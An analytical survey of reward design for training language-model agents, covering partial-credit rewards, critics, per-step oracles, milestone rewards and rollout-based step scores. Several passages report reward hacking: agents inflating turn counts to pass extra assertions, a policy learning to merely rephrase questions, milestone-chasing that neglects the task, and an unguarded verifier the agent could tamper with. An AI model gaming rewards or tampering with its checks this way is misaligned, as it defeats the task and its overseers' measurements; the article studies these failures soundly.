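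| Assertions passed | Count (T1) | Fraction | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median task has four assertions, so an agent that solves it completely earns 0.2, while one that passes half the assertions in a 20-assertion task earns 0.5. The largest tasks have about 35 assertions and can be worth 1.75. The agent has no reason to neglect small tasks, because it doesn't choose which tasks it gets. But large tasks have more influence on the model's weights, because their rewards vary over a wider range.

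Under GRPO, rewarding the count of requirements met or the fraction met would make no difference, because all attempts in a group share the same task and GRPO cancels any constant factor. The choice matters for T1 because T1 uses proximal policy optimization with one attempt per task and does not rescale the rewards.

Counting assertions is fair only if each represents a similar amount of work, which Yang and colleagues call an approximate design principle. The scale doesn't apply when the verifier's detailed report is missing or unreadable. A solved task then earns 1 and an unsolved one 0, so solving a four-assertion task earns five times as much without a readable report as with one. Yang and colleagues found detailed reports for 93% of the tasks they sampled, so the exception may affect the other 7%.

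T1 also gives no bonus for finishing, so the last assertion is worth 0.05, the same as any other. Bench2Robust limits partial credit to 0.3, which keeps it below the reward for a completed task unless the agent repeats itself. *CrossEnv* (2026) gives most of its reward for progress, but adds 0.10 for full completion and up to 0.05 for speed. It also subtracts the share of checks that already passed before the agent did anything.

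### How one score reaches many turns

T1's reward is finer than pass/fail, but it still arrives only at the end. A critic, here a second 122-billion-parameter network, spreads it over the turns. With T1's settings, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the reward that the critic predicted just before that token. Here is a made-up attempt that ends with two assertions passed, for a reward of 0.10:

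| Turn | Prediction before the turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the error log | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Repairs the configuration | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Deletes a file that the tests need | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Writes the report | 0.10 | 0 |

The deletion gets the most negative advantage, whereas GRPO would give all four turns the same advantage. The useful repair is also penalized, because its advantage depends on how the whole attempt ended. As with the correct first line in the pen problem, this penalty should average out over many attempts.

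All this depends on the critic's accuracy. Yang and colleagues measure it by explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that the critic predicts. A negative value means that subtracting the prediction adds noise. In their first run, the critic started untrained, and its explained variance began at −33.6 and stayed negative for about half of the recorded steps. They trained the later critic in advance, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. A critic can predict much of the variation just by recognizing which tasks have many assertions, so some of that accuracy may not help it judge which turns were useful. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, a more accurate critic didn't raise the agent's reward.

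### Three runs that differ in too many ways

The main test is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks that Yang and colleagues kept out of training. They report three runs:

| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Critic | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 14,601 from another collection | Original Qwen3.5 | Untrained | 43.8% → 47.2% |
| Count | 37,484, unfiltered | Fine-tuned | Trained in advance | 49.4% → 59.9% |
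| Count | 15,000, filtered | Fine-tuned | Trained in advance | 49.4% → 64.0% |

The fine-tuned model had already learned from successful attempts at the group's own synthetic tasks. The gain with pass/fail rewards was equivalent to three more solved tasks, and the largest gain with the count of requirements met was equivalent to 13. But the runs also differ in task set, starting model and critic, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from partial credit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the runs differed in a technique for keeping training consistent with how the model generates text. They have not yet run the matching pass/fail experiment. The first run's verifiers reported only an overall pass or fail, so it could not have used the count.

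The comparison closest to a controlled test of the filtering is between the two runs with partial credit. After 70 steps, the model trained on filtered tasks scored 61.8% and the other 59.9%, a difference of less than two tasks, while repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint varied by about three. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, a set of 46 harder tasks scored by partial credit, they scored 25.5 and 25.4. The filtered run reached 64.0% at step 110, but this was the best of the checkpoints tested every ten steps, so luck may have raised the score slightly.

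A second comparison replaced T1's algorithm with GRPO and kept the same filtered tasks and reward. GRPO scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while T1's algorithm scored 56.2% after 10. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO needs several long attempts at each task to get a baseline, which leaves fewer different tasks in each batch, and that it must wait for the slowest attempt in each group. The GRPO run was short, but it suggests that partial credit alone doesn't account for T1's result.

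T1's training reward and its test score also rose at different times. Between steps 10 and 50, the average reward kept rising towards 0.345, or about seven assertions passed, while the test score stayed between 55% and 57%. The test score then rose to 64% while the reward stayed nearly flat. The number of assertions passed was therefore a poor guide to when the model got better at finishing whole tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to pass different assertions rather than more of them.

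Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from partial credit in controlled experiments on ordinary programming problems, and those experiments are therefore still better evidence about its value than T1. T1's tasks are harder for the model at the start, which should favour partial credit, but only the missing pass/fail run could confirm this. T1 is strong for its size but well below the leaders. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists Claude 5 Fable at 80.4% with the same agent software.

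### Are the checks worth counting?

A reward based on the number of checks passed can only be as good as the checks. Li, Shi and colleagues start each new task by extending the reference solution, then rewrite the verifier and the instruction to match. They accept a task if the reference solution passes in a fresh sandbox and the agent can learn every tested requirement from the instruction or the files. In a small trial, this order produced valid tasks 74% of the time, compared with 55% when they wrote the instruction first.

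Their generator requires at least four checks per task, covering whether the agent found the relevant evidence, whether an intermediate result is valid, whether the final result is correct, and whether the agent avoided shortcuts such as placeholder files. If a typical four-assertion task in T1 follows this pattern, only one assertion directly tests the final result, and an agent could earn most of the reward without getting that result right.

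The two papers seem to count assertions differently. Li, Shi and colleagues report a median of 17 per task in the first round and 57 in the last, while Yang and colleagues report 4 for tasks drawn from the same rounds. T1 probably counts named tests, each of which can contain several assertions. If so, the agent can lose credit for a whole test by getting one detail wrong, and the reward is coarser than the formula suggests.

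Checks can also miss requirements stated in the instruction. The median share of stated requirements with a matching check rose from 42% in the first round to only 57% in the last. An agent gets no reward for meeting requirements without a check.

Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro review the tasks and reject those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution, or checks too weak to confirm that the goal was met. The first review accepted 5,902 tasks, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. They then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks, which can reveal hidden requirements but can't strengthen weak checks, and reviewed those tasks again. The three groups from the first review add up to 15,000, the size of the finished set, so they seem to have repaired many of the rejected tasks instead of removing them.

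This may help explain why the filtered tasks had so little advantage at step 70. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a significant benefit from filtering synthetic tasks, though it combined the filtering with a change to the reward.

No review of the tasks can catch some exploits. T1's verifier runs inside the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. Yang and colleagues propose making the test files read-only and checking that they are unchanged.

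### Attempts that keep getting longer

T1's reward doesn't penalize extra turns, so an agent gains by continuing as long as it has some chance of passing another assertion. Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably in trials with the 27-billion-parameter model. Li, Shi and colleagues report a training run for a model of that size in which the average rose from about 20 turns to more than 30, while the reward rose from 0.11 to 0.14. If that run also divided by 20, the increase in reward was worth little more than half an assertion, for about ten extra turns.

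*T1* mentions two reward-shaping methods that failed but clearly identifies only one, a length penalty subtracted from the score. With this penalty, the agent's attempts still grew beyond 50 turns. The other method may be a "length-adaptive advantage", which the paper names without giving results. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the penalty failed, but the right size for a subtracted penalty is hard to choose. At 0.001 per turn, for example, passing one more assertion would offset the penalty for 50 turns, while a much larger penalty could teach the agent to give up early.

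The 122-billion-parameter run used no penalty. Its average number of turns rose from 10.4 to about 21 and levelled off after step 60. This average may understate the growth, because the system starts 560 attempts per step, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. The cancelled attempts tend to be the longest, and any partial progress in them receives no reward.

On Terminal-Bench, the trained model averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 for the fine-tuned model it started from. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six tasks that it failed, it ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40.

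*T1* gives a limit of 60 turns for all its tests, but runs under that limit could not average 94.4 turns. Its case studies allow the trained model 500 turns and the fine-tuned model 100, with different limits on text length. If the main scores come from the same runs, the larger allowance may explain some of the 14.6-point gain. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an agent's advantage over its untrained version shrinks, disappears or reverses as the turn limit tightens. Testing both T1 models at several equal limits would show how much of the gain depends on the allowance.

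Some of the extra turns were useful. One task asked for a single file that works as both a Python and a C program. Both models wrote a correct one, but the fine-tuned model failed because it left its compiled test program in the folder. The trained model deleted its own, taking 44 turns instead of 23. Attempts can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one run, nearly all attempts to summarize the agent's history failed, a problem that a length penalty would not have fixed. Without a record of what it had done, the agent repeated work, and the average rose from 22 turns to 30.

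Other projects limit length in more selective ways. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, penalizes length only in successful attempts that exceed a free allowance, so exploring further in a failed attempt carries no penalty. *ProCredit* (2026) examines discounting, which reduces a reward's value for each turn before it arrives. At 5% per turn, a reward 40 turns away counts for only 13% of its value. Discounting shortened attempts at every level of difficulty. The success rate hardly changed on easy tasks but fell on medium and hard ones, where the agent needed the extra turns.

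## Agents checked after each turn (VPR and MiRA)

T1's score comes only after the last command, so a critic has to estimate how much each turn contributed. If a program can judge each turn as it happens, training no longer depends on that estimate. Judging each turn is easiest in games with simple rules. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three such games to compare a reward for each move with a reward for the finished game.

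### A reward for every move

Their method, Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR), needs an "oracle" for each game, a program that accepts or rejects a move:

| Game | How the oracle judges | Moves it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Simulates 10,000 continuations to estimate the value of each move (Monte Carlo tree search) | The move with the highest estimate |
| Sudoku with 40 blanks | Looks up the puzzle's only solution | Any digit that matches the solution |
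| Minesweeper, 5 × 5 with five mines | Lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers | Revealing a cell with the lowest risk, or flagging a certain mine |

The reward for turn t is

r_t = V(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state of the game, a_t is the move, and V is 1 if the oracle accepts the move and 0 otherwise. In Minesweeper, this separates a good decision from a good result. If the safest cell has a 10% chance of hiding a mine, revealing it earns 1 even when the mine goes off.

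Each update uses 128 games. The advantage of the move in game i at turn t is

A_{i,t} = (r_{i,t} − μ_t) / (σ_t + δ)

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at turn t, over all games still in progress, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 96 of the 128 games have a correct move at turn 12, each correct move gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. These apply only to the tokens of that turn, so the model can learn from a correct move in a game that it later loses.

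The 128 games start from different boards, whereas ordinary GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. A correct move on an easy board therefore gets as much credit as one on a hard board. The advantage also excludes all later rewards, so only the oracle can account for how a move affects the rest of the game. The Tic-Tac-Toe oracle looks ahead, but the Minesweeper oracle measures only the risk of the next reveal, even though the safest cell is not always the one that helps most with the rest of the board.

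### Results on the games

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 100 updates with each reward, or 12,800 games. The Tic-Tac-Toe figures are average results against a strong opponent, where 0 is the best possible:

| Reward | Tic-Tac-Toe, moving first / second | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | −0.31 / −0.35 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
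| Final outcome | −0.18 / −0.21 | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Step scores estimated from rollouts | −0.11 / −0.20 | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Oracle for each move | −0.09 / −0.11 | 56.3% | 10.4% |

The oracle gave the best results on all three games. On Sudoku, its advantage probably came from better credit assignment. The outcome reward was probably not too sparse to learn from, since at the untrained model's success rate about 99% of batches of 128 puzzles would contain at least one solved puzzle. On Minesweeper, only about 63% of the first batches would contain a win, and the oracle's relative lead was much larger.

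After the same number of updates, the models trained with the oracle scored higher than the others. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of better sample efficiency, but they don't report how many updates the models needed with each reward to reach the same score. Their error ranges come from repeated tests rather than repeated training runs. They describe three test runs of 100 games each, but 300 games can't give an average of 3.91% or 56.25%. Both match multiples of 1/128, so the tests may have used batches of 128 games.

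They also tested the trained models on seven sets of general questions. The untrained model averaged 60.9%. Training with the outcome reward raised this to 61.2–61.5%, depending on the game, and training with the oracle raised it to 62.2–62.6%. The largest gain was on GPQA, where the score rose from 43.1% to 50.2% after Sudoku training. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, success rose from 24.2% to at most 28.6%, or about six more of the 134 tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 1.4% to at most 2.2%.

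These gains are small. As in the SCOPE-RL experiments, some may come from abilities the model already had, since it started at only 30.0% on AIME 2024, well below the published score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

### Why the outcome signal fades, and when it returns

Yuan and colleagues calculate how strongly each reward pushes the model towards correct moves. Suppose a game has T moves, each correct with probability p, and the model wins only if every move is correct. The average update then has a size of

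- T · p · (1 − p) when the oracle rewards each move
- T · p^T · (1 − p) when only the final result counts

The second is p^(T−1) times the first, so in the earlier ten-step chain with p = 1/2, the outcome signal is 512 times weaker. This comparison leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges rare signals. Including it, with a very large batch, would make the outcome signal only about 32 times weaker.

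The same formula helps explain why the outcome reward did fairly well on Sudoku. A model that solves 3.9% of puzzles with 40 blanks gets about 92% of its moves right, if all moves are equally hard. At that point the outcome signal is about 4% as strong as the oracle's. By the time the model solves 48% of puzzles, the outcome signal is about half as strong as the oracle's. The outcome reward is therefore weakest at the start of training and largely catches up once the model often succeeds.

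A second result shows that if an oracle is wrong about a share ε of moves, the error in the average update is at most proportional to ε. This bound holds for a fixed set of game positions. It doesn't guarantee that a slightly unreliable oracle will help, because even a small error can outweigh a weak correct signal.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of simulations behind the Tic-Tac-Toe oracle. With 1,000 simulations per move, the results were nearly as good as with 10,000. With 100, the model played worse after training than before, scoring −0.48 when it moved first and −0.52 when it moved second. Its average on the general questions also fell, from 60.9% to 58.5%.

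One likely reason is that the oracle accepts only the move with the highest estimate. When several moves are equally good, random error in the simulations determines which one is rewarded, and the model gets no credit for choosing the others. Tic-Tac-Toe has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions, so an exhaustive search could have found every best move exactly.

### Milestones for web agents

No such search is possible for an agent that uses websites. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the checker instead. Its training method, MiRA, rewards progress towards milestones. For the request "Tell me the status of my latest order and when will it arrive", the milestones are to open the account page, go to the order history, identify the most recent order, and extract its status and arrival date.

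Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes the milestones, usually four, from the request and a screenshot. After each step, it also judges which milestones the agent has reached. The agent is a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. A third model, trained for an earlier method called WebRL, judges whether the whole task succeeded, so even the final reward in training comes from a learned judge.

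Gemini's judgements affect the reward only indirectly, as training data for a "potential critic" that predicts the agent's progress from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues give the example of a successful nine-step attempt that reaches its three milestones at steps 2, 4 and 6. Progress rises linearly from 0.33 at step 2 to 0.67 at step 4, so step 3 counts as 0.5. The researchers move the last milestone from step 6 to step 9 so that progress keeps rising while the agent checks its work and finishes.

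The reward for each step is

r′_t = r_t + α · [P(s_{t+1}) − P(s_t)]

where r_t is the ordinary reward for completing the task, P is the predicted progress, and α is 0.3. A step that raises progress from 0.50 to 0.67 earns about 0.05, and a step that undoes this costs the same amount. Before discounting, an agent therefore gains nothing by going back and forth. If it reaches 75% progress and then fails, it earns about 0.23 in total, compared with about 1.3 for a complete success.

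This resembles potential-based reward shaping, an older technique that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The standard formula multiplies P(s_{t+1}) by the discount factor, which is 0.9 in MiRA's training, but MiRA's formula leaves this factor out. An agent stuck at 75% progress would lose 0.0225 per step under the standard formula, but loses nothing in MiRA. MiRA doesn't follow the strict version, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

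### How much the milestones added in training

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map:

| Training of Gemma 3 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the potential critic | About 35% |
| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

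The total gain is from 6.4% to 43.0%, but two-thirds of it came from imitation. The fair measure of the milestone reward is the difference between the last two rows, which is about eight points, or roughly 13 tasks. The lead was similar with eight attempts per task. After the sixth round of training, MiRA's pass@8 was 7.5 points higher with milestones than without, so the milestones did more than make the agent consistent on tasks it could already solve.

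Other choices in the method mattered just as much. MiRA reached only about 33% with a different rule for updating the policy, even though it still used the milestones. Success also varied with α, from 30.9% at α = 0 to 36.4% at α = 0.3 and 25.5% at α = 0.8, where the agent pursued milestones and neglected the task. Wang and colleagues say they chose α on separate validation tasks from WebArena-Lite. But all five scores they report for different α values are exact multiples of 1/165, and the test set has 165 tasks. This suggests that they chose α on the test tasks, which would make the final score somewhat too high.

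The milestones seem to have made agents less likely to get stuck partway, which was their purpose. Agents got stuck in about 33% of cases after imitation, 25% after WebRL and 21% after MiRA. But MiRA's agent stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31% of cases. Wang and colleagues note that the judge of the whole task often checks whether the agent reached the right page but not the details of its answer.

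They do not report how many attempts each method needed to reach the same success rate. A full count would also include the calls to Gemini, which checks the milestones at every step of the training attempts. Like other partial credit, the progress reward does not help an agent that never reaches the first milestone.

BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, uses milestones to divide an attempt into segments and rewards partial progress within each one.

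### Planning with milestones at run time

Milestones can also help an agent without changing its weights. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out the web tasks itself. At each step, it reviewed its history, marked the milestones it had reached, and planned the next one. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, a gain of about 15 tasks.

The gain from planning depended on how much the model could reason at each step. With a limit of 256 tokens, the planning agent solved about 24% of the tasks, hardly more than Gemini without planning. With 8,192 tokens it solved about 32.5%, but each step took around 19 seconds. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens lowered the success rate to about 26%.

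This nine-point gain and the eight-point gain from MiRA's milestone reward come from different models, so they cannot be added. The main results do not include a Gemma agent trained with MiRA that also planned with milestones at run time.

### Judging what an agent remembers

*Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies step rewards to a narrower skill, managing memory. On long tasks, an agent has to decide what to store, update or delete, and which old information to bring back into its working text. The paper's system, VerMem, has seven such operations. A learned model, called the local verifier, scores each operation for relevance, support from the evidence, progress and accuracy. After the attempt, a global verifier judges whether the evidence fits together and whether the final memory is consistent with it.

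The two kinds of feedback combine as

A = A_local + A_global − c

where c is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as using invalid arguments. The local advantage compares an operation with others of the same type, and the global advantage compares the whole attempt with others at the same task. Suppose an agent correctly replaces an outdated date, and this scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average update. If the attempt then fails and has a global advantage of −1, the operation still gets +0.5.

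Sun, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They then tested it there and on two simulated environments, ALFWorld and SciWorld, which involves science tasks:

| Feedback in training | ALFWorld | SciWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome and rule penalties | 40.2 | 33.9 | 53.1 |
| With local feedback | 44.7 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
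| With global feedback | 43.3 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| With both | 46.3 | 43.4 | 62.8 |

On average, local feedback added 5.2 points, global feedback 4.8, and the two together 8.4, so each kept most of its benefit when combined with the other. The global verifier may not account for all of the gain from global feedback, because its judgements make up only three-eighths of the global score. The rest comes from programs that measure whether the answer is correct, whether the agent found the supporting facts, and how efficiently it worked.

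VerMem also reached a 40% success rate with 20% fewer tokens than the best earlier memory system. The finished agent uses these tokens while working, so the figure doesn't show that training needed fewer samples.

### How far to trust each checker

The Sudoku oracle never misjudges a digit, because each puzzle has only one solution. Like other answer checks, it can still reward a lucky guess.

A milestone reward can be wrong because Gemini misreads the page, or because the milestone has little to do with success. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these errors. Attempts that reached every milestone succeeded 79% of the time. About 40% of successful attempts missed at least one milestone, often because the agent found another route. The share of milestones reached still helped predict success: it was higher for a random successful attempt than for a random failed one about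 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This supports MiRA's choice to use milestones for a small progress reward and not as requirements.

VerMem's local verifier has a harder task, because the value of a stored fact may depend on what the agent needs many steps later. Sun, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may reflect errors made by the model that produces them. Training can make such errors worse. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal (2026) found that when a model was trained directly on learned step scores, those scores rose while the results from an exact verifier stayed flat.

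Most agent tasks have no exact oracle, because one would need complete information about the situation and a way to recognize every good next action. Sudoku meets both conditions, but on a website much of the relevant information is on a server the agent can't see, and there are often many good routes to the same result.

*ARE* (2025) describes a platform for testing agents on simulated tasks. Its verifier checks every action that changes the environment. Each scenario comes with a set of correct actions and a graph of which ones must happen before others. The verifier matches the agent's actions to this set, and accepts a match only after it has matched all the actions that must come earlier. This check is detailed, but someone has to prepare the correct actions for every scenario, and an agent that finds a different valid solution may fail.

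A more recent approach is to ask the checker narrower questions. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores an agent's intermediate results by whether they meet the task's explicit conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence. Some of MiRA's milestones could be checked even more strictly. For example, one task is to create a public project with a given name and add three members, and a program could confirm each part in the website's database. But completing "identify the most recent order" changes nothing on the site, so a checker can only infer from the agent's text or later actions whether the agent has identified it.

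## Step scores where no exact check exists

No program can check most lines of mathematical reasoning, or whether a web agent has identified the right order. But if a program can check the final answer, a trainer can estimate how useful a line was by having the model finish the solution many times from just before the line and many times from just after it. If the share of correct answers is lower after the line, the line probably did harm.

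### Scoring a line by its continuations

Here is the failed solution to the pen problem again, with made-up results for eight continuations from each point:

| Point in the solution | Correct answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | 6 of 8 | |
| After line 1 (14 × 3 = 42) | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| After line 2 (10% of 42 is 4.4) | 1 of 8 | −0.625 |
| After line 3 (42 − 4.4 = 37.6) | 0, from the answer check | −0.125 |

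The change at each line can serve as that line's advantage. Line 2, which contains the slip, gets most of the penalty and line 1 gets none, whereas GRPO would penalize all three lines equally. One continuation still succeeded after the slip because the model corrected the discount. The changes add up to −0.75, which is the final reward of 0 minus the success rate at the start. The method therefore divides the attempt's result among its lines without adding any reward.

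Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The fall from 6 to 1 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 5 to 4 easily could be.

Judging this one attempt takes 24 extra rollouts, eight from each of three points. In a group of eight attempts, the estimate for the starting point can come from the attempts themselves. That leaves two points in each attempt, or 128 rollouts on top of the original eight. The number of rollouts rises 17-fold, but the amount of text rises only ninefold if the lines are equally long, because continuations are shorter than full attempts.

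The compute required grows with the number of lines. For an attempt with 100 equal lines, the continuations would add up to the length of about 400 full solutions. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the compute needed to sample from every point prohibitive for long reasoning. For such cases, it scores fixed-length segments and samples solutions as a branching tree, so one continuation can be used in several estimates. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) estimates success at a single intermediate point, because early estimates are noisy and late ones approach the outcome reward.

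### Math-Shepherd: a model trained on the estimates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used such estimates to train a process reward model without human labels. A 7-billion-parameter model finished each partial solution eight times. The researchers considered a soft label for each step, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any succeeds. They trained the reward model on hard labels because these were simpler to implement. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, which would have taken more than 17 million continuations if each solution had five steps.

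The faulty line in the pen problem would get a good hard label, since one of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. This becomes more likely with more continuations. If a model recovers from a mistake one time in eight, the mistake gets a good label 41% of the time with four continuations and 66% of the time with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter model were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. The labels used for training came from the smaller model and eight continuations, so they may have been less accurate.

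They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with a reward after every step. The comparison method used a learned model that scored only the whole solution:

| Starting model and test | Before | Whole-solution score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

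GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. The step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 points, but Wang, Li and colleagues did not measure whether the model needed fewer rollouts. Both rewards came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores beat an exact check of the answer.

Step labels estimated from rollouts measure whether a particular model can still reach the answer, which, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, is different from whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail after a correct step, and a model that often checks its own work may succeed after a wrong one, which makes the wrong step's score too high. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for this overestimate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), reward models trained on rollout estimates did worst on ProcessBench,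 a test of finding mistakes in solutions, despite having the most data, while models trained on human labels did best with the least.

For training a policy, though, a step's chance of leading to the answer may be more useful than its correctness. A step that restates the question is correct but gets no closer to the answer, and a wrong guess can lead to a discovery. Estimating that chance still requires an answer key, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, so the estimate replaces the step labels but not the final check.

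### VinePPO: the estimates without a model

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did without the reward model in *VinePPO*. During training, they sampled nine continuations from each step boundary and used the change in success rate over a step as the advantage of every token in it. They used the continuations only to estimate these values and didn't train the policy on them directly.

They compared VinePPO with ordinary proximal policy optimization, which gets its values from a critic. Every other setting was the same, so the comparison isolates the quality of the estimates. VinePPO reached the best accuracy of the ordinary method with far fewer updates:

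| Model | Fewer updates | Less time | Slowdown per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 9-fold | 3.0-fold | Up to 5-fold |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 2.8-fold | 1.51-fold | Up to 2-fold |

VinePPO needs fewer updates, but each one requires much more generated text. If a solution has five equal steps, generating nine continuations from each of the four points between steps adds as much text as 18 full solutions. Each update would then need about 19 times as much text, so the total would roughly double even with one-ninth as many updates. Training time still fell, because software can generate many continuations in parallel and VinePPO has no critic to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tried one and three continuations per point, but nine gave the best accuracy and the fastest training overall.

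The critic in the VinePPO experiments explained 70–90% of the variation in rewards, which is usually a sign of a well-trained critic. But for most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance. It also made larger errors towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like anything in its training data, while VinePPO's own estimates became more accurate there. Critics in other methods, such as T1's, could be just as poor at choosing between steps.

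Rollout estimates don't always help. In Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, they did worse than the plain outcome reward.

Some methods assign credit without extra rollouts. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the model's answer changes when one token is masked, then gives more influential tokens a larger share of the attempt's advantage. Average accuracy rose from 51.3% with GRPO to 53.7% with this method. A faster version, which approximates the influence of all tokens in one pass, reached 53.2%, while assigning the shares at random gave 51.1%. The method only redistributes an existing advantage, so a group in which every attempt fails still produces no update.

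### Progress under a different model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) estimate success with a separate model, the prover. They reward each step by how much it changes the prover's success rate, and add this to the outcome reward. They use a separate model because rewarding progress under the policy itself gives the same average update as the outcome reward alone. This is consistent with VinePPO's results, because VinePPO's better estimates reduce the noise around that average.

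The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails from every point, and a very strong one succeeds from every point, so in both cases the change is close to zero. One way to adjust its strength is to let it make K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If the policy's success rate is q, the prover's is

1 − (1 − q)^K

A step that raises q from 2% to 5% is hard to detect with a few rollouts. With K = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 7.8% to 18.5%, which is easier to detect. But in the pen problem, where q falls from 75% to 12.5%, a prover with K = 32 would still succeed 98.6% of the time after the slip, so the mistake would seem almost harmless.

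Setlur and colleagues also explain why they reward the change in the prover's success rate rather than the rate itself. A strong prover has a high success rate after almost any line, including one that only restates the question. When they rewarded that rate directly, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

A second model, the process advantage verifier, learns to predict the prover's progress, so the main training run does not need fresh continuations. With models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, this method matched the accuracy of training with an outcome reward alone in about a fifth to a sixth of the training iterations, and its final accuracy was more than 7% higher. That comparison leaves out the rollouts used to produce the verifier's training data, an overhead that is easier to justify if several runs share one verifier.

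The smaller model was the best prover for both policies. It remained useful even after they overtook it within a few updates, so the policies were not simply imitating a stronger teacher. Combined with a search guided by the verifier, the trained policy also solved many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is evidence that progress rewards can help with exploration as well as credit assignment, at least when the prover sometimes succeeds.

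### A language model that scores progress

A general model can also judge progress from the attempt itself. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July 2026, has a model rate an attempt on a scale of 20 levels. The score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives level 15 a probability of 60% and level 16 a probability of 40%, the score is 15.4. Such scores rarely tie, so GRPO can nearly always rank the attempts. On pairs of terminal attempts, a judge's whole-number scores tied 27% of the time, while the weighted scores never tied.

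The paper tested these scores as an addition to the outcome reward in two very different settings:

| | Simulated robot task | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | π0, a robot control model | Qwen3-8B |
| What the judge scores | Progress in ten images of each attempt | Each whole answer, by comparison with others |
| Weight of the score | 1 | 0.1 |
| Training runs | 5 | 3 |
| Saving in steps | About 1.8-fold | About 1.1-fold |

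The robot also reached a higher final success rate, 76% compared with 69% for the sparse reward. The saving held for target success rates from 20% to 60%.

Several differences could explain the gap. The robot receives scores throughout an attempt, so it can learn which movements helped. On MATH, each answer gets one score, which can rank answers but cannot identify the faulty line. A weight of 0.1 also changes the ranking very little when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The two experiments also used different training algorithms, and the robot's algorithm stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly. Finding the main cause would require a test that changed only one of these factors.

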